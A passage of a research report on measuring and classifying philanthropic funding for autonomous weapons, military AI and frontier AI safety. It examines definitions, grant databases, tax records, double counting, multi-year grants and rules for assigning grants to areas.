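# Measuring how philanthropic money divides among autonomous weapons, military AI and frontier AI safety

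## The three areas and the money in question

Philanthropic donors pay for work on three kinds of danger from artificial intelligence (AI). The first is autonomous weapons, which attack targets that no human has picked. The second is the wider use of AI by armed forces, such as in software that advises commanders. The third is severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Work to reduce this third danger is called frontier AI safety. People deciding where to give, or criticising where others have given, will want to know what share of the money goes to each area.

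No published count seems to cover all three areas. Most tallies cover only AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, collects several older estimates, including one of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) keeps a running list of what the main AI safety funders give. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the grants of one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and puts 86% of the money under a single AI heading. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that roughly one dollar goes to philanthropic safety and security research for every four hundred invested in advancing AI capabilities, but this ratio doesn't show how donors divide their own money. The closest source is Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*,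 written for donors in 2022, which covers autonomous weapons and other military AI together. It calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded, but its summary gives no dollar figure for funding of either.

So anyone who wants to know how the money divides has to piece together an estimate, and the result will depend a good deal on where they draw the lines between the areas.

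### Where each area begins and ends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An armed drone that searches a stretch of road and dives on a vehicle it has chosen meets the definition. Russia's Lancet may be a real example. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a drone that finds targets independently and crashes into them, though the paper attributes the claim that it uses AI targeting to reports. A grant to draft rules for such drones belongs under autonomous weapons.

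The case is harder when the drone's crew has told it what to look for. Diplomats have spent years on this in a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group revises its draft from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a combination of weapon and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. At the group's September 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript, delegations asked about weapons that hunt within a set of targets. The answer was that a system stays inside the definition if the crew names a class of target, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to hit. If the crew has itself identified a particular formation, the draft treats that case separately.

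The verbs in the draft have also changed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* shows that an earlier version referred only to selecting and engaging a target. The chair later restored "identify" and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, added a subparagraph to address the concern that the extra word would narrow the scope. This probably matters little for sorting grants, since an organisation that works on the talks works on the whole text. But the wording is still provisional. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

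Neither the short definition nor the UN's requires any AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues quote a similar American definition and note that critics complain it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They also mention the Harpy, an Israeli munition of the late 1980s that homes in on radar. A tally of money spent on addressing dangers from AI needs a common-sense limit that excludes grants for clearing old mines, even if a mine arguably fits the definition.

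For dividing the money into shares, military AI means the military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons: decision support, early warning, intelligence analysis, and command and control. A system that recommends targets to an officer counts as military AI because the officer still decides whether to strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two deployed command-and-control systems, Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel.

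They would not accept this classification, though. Their own proposal sets two conditions for what they call an AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings AI-specific risks, such as failing in terrain unlike its training data. The AI must also contribute to a decision about lethal force, or advise on one, "with or without human oversight". A system that advises on targets meets both conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems that join AI to physical armaments and excludes AI that helps humans with anything from strategy to target identification. If a foundation paid for a study of Lavender, the same grant would count as work on autonomous weapons under the wider definition and as work on military AI under the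 narrower one.

A practical argument for the narrower line is that the policy discussions have been separate. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that debate on autonomous weapons has historically taken place mainly in Geneva, while decision-support systems drew particular attention only after reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine in 2025. The UN General Assembly then agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on military AI more broadly. Organisations tend to apply for money to work on one of these discussions or the other, so their grant descriptions can often be sorted the same way.

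One objection to this line is that the human may have little real control. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that decision-support systems compress the steps from finding a target to striking it so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible. If that is right, an officer's approval of what the system proposes does little to separate military AI from autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also point out that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it attacks) may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. These are good reasons to doubt the line as a moral or legal distinction, but it still works reasonably well for classifying funding, provided that everyone can see where it is drawn.

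Frontier AI safety covers technical, policy and training work meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the US Congress, define frontier models as the most advanced of the models that developers pretrain on large datasets and that people can then put to many uses. Testing whether such a model misleads the people it works for is frontier AI safety work, and donors fund it. *Funding* (2026), a list of funders, records a call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models.

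If the team ran almost the same tests to find out whether an army could trust the model to plan operations, the grant would belong under military AI, because its subject would be military use. "Severe" is the looser word in the definition. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models, and the effects of AI on young people. Some of that plainly falls inside the area, but at least the work on young people probably doesn't.

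### Why the areas overlap

In ordinary speech, military AI covers a very wide range of projects, including autonomous weapons, so the definition above has to subtract those weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The office counted more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon, and the ten it surveyed included tools for identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. A think tank with a grant to study "military AI" could spend the money on any of this, including weapons. Adding its whole grant to a separate total for autonomous weapons would risk counting some dollars twice.

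The armed forces now use frontier models. Four US AI companies signed contracts with the Defense Department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, and Harris and Cho cite reports that the department and national security agencies have used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two more general-purpose systems in August 2026. Eleven days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue for.

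The dispute behind Anthropic's removal involves all three areas. Harris and Cho write that in February 2026 the company said it had asked for two exceptions to the military's use of Claude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said today's frontier models are not reliable enough for such weapons. OpenAI kept working with the Pentagon under terms that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons but permit other military work. A researcher who studied whether such terms hold up would be working on frontier model reliability, military AI and autonomous weapons, quite possibly under a single grant.

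Donors may also fund work in one area for reasons that belong to another. The Future of Life Institute argues that governing autonomous weapons is a rehearsal for governing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks), because both involve arms races, secrecy and a possible loss of control. A donor who found this convincing might pay for treaty work on weapons and regard it as AI safety. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* page describes a grant of $101,187 for a working group on the military applications of AI, with experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe. The funder filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which would place it in frontier AI safety, although its subject is military AI. Classifying grants by subject seems better, since an outsider can check what a grant paid for more easily than why someone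 gave it.

### Which money counts

This report counts gifts and grants from individuals, foundations and pooled funds as philanthropic money. It excludes four larger streams of funding.

This report excludes government grants because they reflect the priorities of states rather than donors. One example is AI Forge, a programme of two US government research agencies that pays universities for work on controlling and interpreting AI. The Alignment Project is harder to classify. Manifund describes it as a pooled fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with backing from Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so the philanthropic share can't be calculated.

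This tally excludes companies' own safety teams, because a firm that pays staff to make its product safer has not given anything away. It also excludes company support for outsiders, because it covers only individuals, foundations and pooled funds. Such support is closer to a gift, and a different tally might reasonably include it. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has promised $5 million for safety research, for example, and Nvidia has committed computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The OpenAI Foundation is included, although its wealth consists largely of a stake in OpenAI.

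Defence budgets pay for building and using the systems whose dangers worry the donors. If counted, they would also far exceed all the other funding, as the four contracts of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million.

Investments are excluded because the investor keeps a stake and hopes for a return. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder in AI safety, according to Manifund. It also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so the usual reason for excluding investments hardly applies. It still seems right to leave both the investment and the donation out of a count of AI grants, because the investment buys shares and the donation goes to fighting malaria.

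### Who gives and who receives

Peace and security foundations come to AI from older concerns with war, arms control and human rights. The Packard Foundation, which also has many other interests, belongs partly to this group, and its records show that it has paid for membership of the Peace and Security Funders Group. Its *Council on Foreign Relations* entry lists $150,000 in 2026 for a programme on the ethics of AI in war and surveillance. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry lists another $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for dialogues among scientists on reducing risks from AI, so one donor can easily fall into more than one area. Hewlett combines areas within a single programme, which Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation launches $100M initiative targeting AI, biotechnology and quantum security* describes as providing $20 million a year through 2031 for AI and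 two other technologies.

Donors focused on catastrophic risk choose causes by how much they might reduce the chance of global disasters. These donors include Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Pooled funds collect money from several donors and choose the grants on their behalf. Astralis, which works on the safety of advanced AI, draws on more than a dozen donors in several countries. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* describes a pool of 14 foundations that supports 30 organisations and has much broader aims than Astralis.

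Among the recipients, campaigns such as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with a new secretariat in Geneva, press governments for new rules. Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security produce policy research and bring officials and experts together. Research groups such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research do the technical work of testing models and finding ways to control them. An organisation can be both a recipient and a funder. The Future of Life Institute advocates a ban on some autonomous weapons and also makes grants. Manifund counts eight grants from it in 2025, worth $7.08 million in total.

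## Grant records and what each counts as money

The fullest list of AI safety grants is Trace, a database launched in August 2026 by Manifund, which also runs a platform where donors fund projects in public. According to *Announcing Trace*, it then listed over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion in total. By 1 November, Manifund put the total at $3.5 billion and the number of grants at over 4,900. The total had grown by a quarter and the number of grants by about a tenth, so either the new grants are unusually large or someone revised old entries upwards. Both dollar totals cover many years of giving.

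Trace is a good place to start, but Manifund built it to follow AI safety money. Anyone looking for grants on weapons also needs the records of peace and security foundations. The people who compile those records use different categories and much older data.

### Records of AI safety donors

Automated scripts copy most of Trace's entries from funders' websites. Manifund lists about two dozen sources, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, US tax filings and announcements by recipients. One source is an older donations list by Vipul Naik, who asked Manifund to warn users that he had not fully vetted his data. Another is the UK AI Security Institute, whose grants are government money rather than philanthropy.

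AI software assigned most of the cause tags in Trace, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. A more basic problem for comparing the three areas is coverage, because Manifund has not tried to be comprehensive outside AI safety. According to the launch post, Trace includes many animal welfare grants only because they came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. If a search for autonomous weapons finds very little, the reason could be that nobody has entered the grants.

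Some of the money in Trace is not broken down into grants, because Manifund enters a lump sum, labelled as an estimate, when a funder doesn't report. The clearest example is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. Manifund estimates that it gave $15.0 million in 2025, but its account on Manifund's platform shows only $1.75 million that year, across 17 grants. Over the fund's whole life, Trace itemises 9% of an estimated $47 million. A rough guess is probably better than a zero for totalling AI safety money, but it is much less useful for dividing money among areas, because nobody can check what the $13 million without named recipients paid for.

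Coefficient Giving keeps a separate public list of grants for each of its funds. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes these lists as covering the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months. Staff sometimes wait for a recipient to make its own announcement, and sometimes group similar grants into one entry. An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gave three reasons for leaving a grant out: the safety of recipients under hostile governments, a recipient's wish for privacy, and the risk that opponents on a contentious political issue would learn the recipient's plans. The last reason seems more likely to apply to policy advocacy than to laboratory research. If so, the lists understate policy work more than technical work.

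The lists also don't fit well with other figures from Coefficient Giving. In October 2026, the page for its main AI fund, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, showed 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). That is $26.7 million more than the page shows for the whole fund, even though it covers only some kinds of AI work.

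Manifund takes this as evidence that the public lists understate Coefficient's AI giving. It also names three large grants missing from the lists, including $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Those three date from 2026, so they can't explain a gap in 2025. Some grants from 2025 may be unpublished, and others may be listed under a later date, since Coefficient Giving tells recipients in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that a grant normally becomes public only after payment. Some of the fieldbuilding money could also be in a second fund, for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks, which lists another 43 grants worth $85.0 million for 2025. The two funds' pages total $409.3 million, which is enough to include the $351 million. Coefficient Giving has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

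Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety alone, across more than 200 grants. The AI fund's page lists fewer grants than that for all its work, possibly because it groups some grants into single entries.

Figures taken from the pages can soon go out of date. Manifund noticed that the 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund had dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in about two weeks, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. A tally that uses these pages should give the date of access.

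Smaller funders' records have similar gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds until it closed in August 2026, has 700 grants worth $30.6 million in its public database, while a payout chart from the same organisation shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. Privacy may explain some of the difference. *April 2023*, a payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), mentions 52 recipients who received $1.41 million between them and asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. For 2025, the database and the chart both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340.

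### Tax returns

American non-profits file Form 990 with the tax authority every year. Private foundations file a version called Form 990-PF, which lists their grants. These returns are especially useful because a foundation has to file even if it publishes nothing about its grants online. But a foundation whose financial year ends in December can, with an extension, file as late as the following November, so in autumn 2026 the returns for 2025 were still coming in.

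Funders based abroad may not file public tax returns in the United States. Manifund describes Macroscopic, an AI safety funder, as a Swiss non-profit, and Astralis as a British one with a Swedish sister foundation. Individuals who give directly don't file public returns either.

Coefficient Giving is hard to follow through tax returns even though it is American. According to its guidance for recipients, it usually doesn't make grants itself but recommends them to the Good Ventures Foundation, its own Action Fund, or donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity for which the donor suggests grants but the charity legally makes them. The charity's tax return lists each recipient but not whose account the money came from. Reconstructing Coefficient's giving would therefore require returns from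 at least four filers, and two of those filers' returns wouldn't separate Coefficient's grants from those of other account holders.

Trace therefore needs both kinds of source. Tax returns help identify foundations that publish little, and funders' own pages can show who chose a payment. Combining the two risks counting the same grant twice, once under Coefficient's name and once under the community foundation's. Whoever merges the lists has to match amounts, dates and recipients by hand or rely on software to do it.

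### Records of peace foundations

The nearest equivalent for peace work is the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, by Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group. Its first edition (2016) counted 1,999 grants from 288 foundations in 2013, totalling $283 million. Foundation Center, a research organisation that later became part of Candid, started with public data on the grants of large US foundations and added what other foundations sent in. The Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, helped decide which grants to include.

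Later editions report higher totals. Candid's *Peace and Security Funding Index* page gives $357 million for 2014. The most recent published figures seem to be those for 2017, eight years before 2025, the year of interest here. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) reports that 330 foundations made 2,162 grants worth $435.4 million in 2017. A library entry for the *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2020) advertises updated data but gives no totals or data year, and may describe the same report under a later date.

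The Index also puts peace and security grants at 1.2% of the nearly $33 billion that 1,000 of the largest US foundations gave in 2017. This percentage covers only peace funders within that group. The $435.4 million total also includes funders outside it, so dividing it by $33 billion gives a slightly higher share, about 1.3%. The difference was larger in the first edition, where only 182 of the 288 peace funders belonged to the group. That is why the 2013 share was only 0.6% of about $25 billion, although the total was $283 million. The percentages exclude grants under $10,000.

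None of the Index's 24 issue areas isolates AI or autonomous weapons. The closest in the 2017 data are these:

| Issue area in the 2017 data | Amount | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Issues | $48.1 million | 203 |
| Weapons | $44.9 million | 52 |
| National Security, Foreign Policy, and Diplomacy | $27.0 million | 171 |
| Cybersecurity | $7.8 million | 31 |
| Militarism | $1.2 million | 8 |

The 2013 data had a line for "Military Technologies", with five grants worth $0.3 million. By 2017 that line was gone, as were separate lines for small arms, the arms trade, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The compilers probably merged all four into "Weapons". The four lines totaled about $0.6 million in 2013, while "Weapons" totaled $44.9 million in 2017. A jump this large looks more like a change in how the compilers sorted grants, though some of the increase may be real. The $44.9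 million could include a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the published table doesn't show how much of the money, if any, went to work on AI.

There are two further reasons not to treat an issue area as a share of the total. First, the compilers count a grant's full value under every area it fits, so the three main headings for 2017 add up to $548.5 million, $113.1 million more than all the grants together. Second, most of the grants in 2013 were placed in categories labelled "Other", often because their descriptions were too vague. One was a grant to the International Peace Institute for "general operating support". A foundation that gave unrestricted money to a group working on autonomous weapons might well have described the grant the same way. Tribune International's *Peace & Security Funds greatly contribute to global peace and stability* quotes Larry McGill of Foundation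 Center asking funders for more detail, both in the information they send directly and on their tax forms.

A companion tool, the Peace and Security Funding Map, is more promising because researchers can read descriptions of individual grants instead of relying on someone else's categories. InfluenceWatch dates the Map's launch to November 2019. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group include the US government among the funders on the Map, so researchers have to remove government grants before comparing its figures with philanthropic giving. The Index needs a similar check because the third-largest funder in its 2013 list, the National Endowment for Democracy ($17.7 million), gets its money mostly from the US Congress.

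These records show almost no overlap between peace foundations and AI safety donors. The ten largest funders in the Index for 2017 include the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ford Foundation. Trace doesn't list any of these among its sources, though some of their grants may be included through tax filings. None of the funders profiled in Manifund's bulletin is in the Index's top ten. The one possible overlap is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, in ninth place with $14.5 million. Coefficient Giving now recommends grants through an account there, so a peace grant it chose could appear in such a list under the community foundation's name.

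This is how a count can miss grants on both sides. A researcher could miss the Packard Foundation's grant on the ethics of AI in war and surveillance because Packard is not one of Trace's named sources, a tax return covering 2026 won't arrive until 2027, and the Index's published figures stop almost a decade earlier. Packard's own grants page lists the grant, but the researcher would need to think of looking there. Conversely, someone who searched only the big peace foundations would miss Open Philanthropy's grant for a working group on military AI.

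Relying on Trace alone would make frontier AI safety look more dominant than it is, because its donors are better documented. Counting the whole "Weapons" line as money for autonomous weapons would err the other way, overstating that funding by probably much more than the true amount. Adding Trace to the Index doesn't solve the problem, because shares can't be calculated from a 2025 total for one area and a 2017 total for another. For autonomous weapons and military AI, there seems to be no substitute for going through likely funders' grants one at a time.

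### Asking the field

Field surveys collect information from people, so they can cover things that grant records leave out. For its landscape review, the European AI & Society Fund surveyed the organisations it supports about their needs. It interviewed foundations that were not yet its partners about what encouraged them to fund work on AI or put them off. It also researched who was already funding in Europe, building on a 2021 mapping exercise.

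This is a sensible way to find out why the field isn't getting money. The fund concluded that the field is under-resourced and that civil society groups want to do far more than it can pay for. But its grantees have already received money from at least one funder, and the foundations it interviewed had stayed outside the pool. Groups that applied and failed might describe the field differently. The fund and its grantees are also raising money for this work, which gives them a reason to report a shortage, though they may still be right.

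*Philanthropy for a safe, healthy, and just world* (Knight, Bradford and colleagues, 2020) reports an open survey on peace work that drew 823 usable responses in early 2019. The most common reason organisations gave for staying out of peacebuilding was that it is too political (43.2%), followed by a lack of evidence for what works (24.3%). Endowed foundations were the least committed type of organisation. These findings might help to explain why some foundations also avoid work on autonomous weapons.

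For dollar amounts, however, Knight and colleagues went back to the Index, citing $328.2 million for peace and security in 2016. An open survey can't easily produce such a total, because nobody knows how many organisations saw it and didn't answer, and one very large respondent can dominate the results. In this survey, the median organisation had seven full-time employees, but the average was 636 because one respondent reported 340,000. AI safety funding is so concentrated among a few funders that a survey which missed Coefficient Giving would be nearly worthless for measuring dollars.

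A survey could be especially useful for general support, meaning grants to an organisation as a whole. A database might show that a disarmament group received $500,000, but only the group can say how much staff time it spent on AI. Asking twenty or thirty recipients for that figure would probably improve an estimate more than searching the databases again, though their answers would be rough.

### Recommended, committed, disbursed and spent

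A grant passes through several stages, and different funders publish figures from different stages. So far, this report has counted as money whatever figure each funder chose to record.

SFF's evaluators recommend grants, and the donors behind the fund pay them. On 30 September 2026, SFF announced recommendations totalling $64.58 million for its main round. Manifund found that the total had fallen to $63.13 million by mid-October. In the meantime, SFF had publicly withdrawn one recommendation, although it had already paid the same person an earlier grant. For the Long-Term Future Fund, Bergal and colleagues report $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid out, so a tally of recommendations would be about 7% higher than a tally of payments.

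Coefficient Giving's grant recommendations are in effect commitments, which are promises of money that the funder may pay all at once or over several years. It calls them recommendations because outside partners have to approve them, but it says that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone on to receive funding.

The OpenAI Foundation shows how much a funder's promises and payments can differ. Manifund cites a report by Inside Philanthropy on 29 September 2026 that the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, approved grant agreements for over $750 million, and disbursed nearly $200 million, a little under a quarter of what it had announced. The gap isn't improper, since a large foundation would be unwise to hand over several years' money in its first months, but a newspaper could correctly report any of the three figures.

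Those figures also cover medical research and other work besides AI. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million for its AI resilience programme, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of the grants. Inside Philanthropy noted that the foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year refers to agreements approved rather than cash paid.

Announced money is not always paid. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund believes that the money was never given, and the statement is no longer on the foundation's website. If Manifund is right, an estimate based on announcements would have been $20 million too high every year.

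Tax returns can help here, because Form 990-PF lists the grants a foundation paid during the year separately from those it approved for future payment. The total of the paid grants is close to the amount disbursed. Foundations' websites often list grants on a different basis. The Hewlett Foundation's *Grants* page, for example, lists grants once the board has approved them, which may be well before the last payment.

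Spending comes last, when the recipient uses the money, and hardly anyone reports it grant by grant. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes grants to them, had raised $71 million in total by September 2026, according to its chief executive. Its published running totals show $9.15 million in grants to others by 1 November. Grant databases don't show how much of the rest has gone on courses, staff and other costs and how much is still in the bank. The Long-Term Future Fund closed with about $3.7 million that donors had given but no project had yet received.

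In its guidance, Coefficient Giving asks recipients of project grants to return any money left unused at the end of the grant, unless it agrees to an extension. Recipients of general support don't have to return unused money. The guidance also uses "formally committed" for money the recipient has agreed to spend, which is easy to confuse with the funder's own, much earlier commitment. For example, if a laboratory has ordered computers but not yet paid for them, their cost is formally committed in this sense.

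Commitments are usually the practical choice for comparing the three areas, because funders publish them more often than payments. Payments would better show what money organisations had available in a given year. Mixing the two would distort the comparison. If one used the $815 million commitment figure for the OpenAI Foundation and payments for a group of peace foundations, part of the difference between the areas would come from accounting.

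### The same dollar twice

In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million for general support over three years. BlueDot then began to regrant, which means passing on money from funders as grants of its own. In BlueDot's list, Manifund found only 17 such grants for 2025, totaling $9,516, but about $9.14 million in grants from January through October 2026.

The grants that the two organisations made over the two years total $34.7 million. If BlueDot's grants all came out of Coefficient's money, that total counts $9.14 million twice, and only $25.6 million entered the field. BlueDot has other donors, who may have funded some of its grants. If the tally also includes those donors' gifts to BlueDot, it still counts the money twice. If the donors never published their gifts, their money would be counted only once, because BlueDot's grants would be the only public evidence of it.

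Regranted money can be counted consistently in two ways. The first counts money when it leaves the original donor, so Coefficient's grant to BlueDot counts as $25.6 million and BlueDot's own grants count as zero. The second counts money where it ends up, with $9.14 million going to BlueDot's grantees and the remaining $16.5 million staying with BlueDot. Both methods give a total of $25.6 million. The first is easier because it doesn't require tracing BlueDot's spending back to particular donors. The second is better for sorting money by subject because BlueDot supports biosecurity as well as AI safety.

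Tallying each year separately hides the double counting but does not remove it. A 2025 tally would include Coefficient's grant and very little from BlueDot. A 2026 tally would include BlueDot's $9.14 million as new money, even if most of it came from the grant already counted in 2025. Neither tally contains an obvious duplicate, but adding them together counts some dollars twice.

To handle regranting, Foundation Center excluded grants between foundations in the Index from the overall total. It kept them in the ranking of top funders to show everything each foundation had committed. The amounts in the ranking therefore add up to a different figure from the overall total, even for the same group of foundations.

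Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one row of its bulletin, but doubts that this changes the overall result much. That seems right for the field as a whole, because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than every other funder. Double counting matters more for small funders. The $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund granted through Manifund in 2025 equals about 30% of the $5.9 million that Manifund reports for its whole platform that year. In an area that totals only a few million dollars, counting one regranting organisation's money twice could badly distort the result.

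### Grants that last several years

In September 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. The funder's description appears in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Because the grant covers three years, a total for 2025 could include all of it or only part.

By the usual method in grant databases, all of it is. Recipients often do the same. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) is FAR.AI's own announcement of its funding commitments for 2025, and most of that headline figure could be this one grant. But FAR.AI presumably didn't plan to spend three years' money in the last four months of the year. One could give each of the first three calendar years an equal third, or spread the grant evenly over 36 months beginning in September 2025. In millions of dollars,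 the choices work out like this:

| Counting rule | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in the year of the commitment | 28.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Even monthly spread from September 2025 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

For 2025, the figure in the top row is nine times the figure in the bottom row. Spreading the grant evenly across months is only an assumption, since the funder might have paid more at the beginning, or FAR.AI might need time to hire people and spend more towards the end. The monthly method is still likely to give a figure closer to FAR.AI's actual budget for the year. Counting the whole grant in 2025 makes more sense if the question is what donors decided to support that year.

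Multi-year grants have been getting bigger. In its 2026 account of scaling up, Coefficient Giving mentions $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Each would create a spike in whichever year the funder committed the money. A reader comparing 2026 with 2025 might then conclude that budgets had risen sharply, when much of the money was for 2027 and later.

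Counting a multi-year grant in full in its first year, rather than spreading it over its term, can greatly change each area's share of the money. If donors promise one area $3 million over three years and give another $1 million that they plan to renew each year, both areas have $1 million a year to spend. Counting commitments in full gives the first area 75% of the money in the first year and none in the next two, while spreading the grant gives each area half every year. AI safety donors make some very large multi-year grants. If funders of work on autonomous weapons mostly renew small grants each year, a count of commitments for 2025 will exaggerate the difference between the areas' budgets.

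## Grants that serve more than one area

After settling on a consistent measure of money and a consistent year, whoever compiles a tally still has to assign each grant to an area. A grant to draft treaty text on autonomous weapons is easy to place, but a grant to a think tank that writes about both computer chips and military drones is much harder. Some of the largest security grants are of this second kind.

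Dividing grants among areas requires an assignment rule, which states how much of a grant counts under each area. The four obvious options are searching for keywords, going by a grant's main purpose, dividing the grant into fractions, and counting the full amount under every area it touches. For a single large grant, the choice can change the figure for military AI by millions of dollars.

### One think tank under four rules

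Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are a good test of how to classify grants that serve more than one area. Open Philanthropy filed at least five of them under potential risks from advanced AI. The page for the largest grant is on the website of Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation.

| Stated purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Planning grant for possible projects on AI governance | $24,350 | not given |
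| Working group on risks from military uses of AI | $101,187 | 18 months |
| Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security (October 2020) | $116,744 | not given |
| AI policy and governance (July 2022) | $5,149,398 | three years |
| AI policy and governance (follow-up) | $8,324,325 | three years |

The two governance grants make up 98% of the $13.7 million in the table, and their stated purposes are the vaguest. CNAS's pages describe the work more clearly. In August 2022, a month after the first of the two grants, CNAS (2022) announced a project on AI safety and stability with Open Philanthropy's support. It had three parts: preventing catastrophic AI failures, improving the Defense Department's processes for safe AI, and governing compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs). The announcement presented all of it as national security work.

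The project has since grown. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* lists five lines of effort:

- risks from advanced AI, including loss of control
- compute
- the US military's processes for safe AI
- Chinese decision-making on AI and stability
- economic tools that shape how AI spreads

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds the project. CNAS doesn't say which grant pays for it, but the $8.3 million grant matches the project's funder and subject, so it seems reasonable to assume that it supports these five lines.

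A keyword search is quick and anyone can repeat it, but searching the five grants' stated purposes for "military" finds only the working group's grant, which accounts for less than 1% of the money. A search for "security" that includes recipients' names finds all five grants, because the word is in the think tank's name.

Keyword searches can also overcount. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page describes a $275,000 grant in October 2024 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), another Washington think tank. The description mentions the military only once, in a list that also includes the future of work, cybersecurity and biotechnology, but a search for "military" would count the full $275,000.

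The main-purpose rule counts the whole grant toward whichever area takes up most of it. This works well for grants with one clear subject, and most grants to technical researchers probably have one. A person applying the rule to the $8.3 million grant would probably choose frontier AI safety and so count none of the money toward military AI.

One mistake like this may not matter much, but the mistakes are unlikely to cancel out. Large AI programmes with a small military component seem to be more common than large military programmes with a small component on frontier models. If so, the main-purpose rule will usually undercount funding for the smaller area and overcount it for the larger one.

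Fractions avoid this problem. For each area, one multiplies the amount of every grant by the fraction assigned to that area and adds up the results:

T(a) = Σ m(g) × f(g, a)

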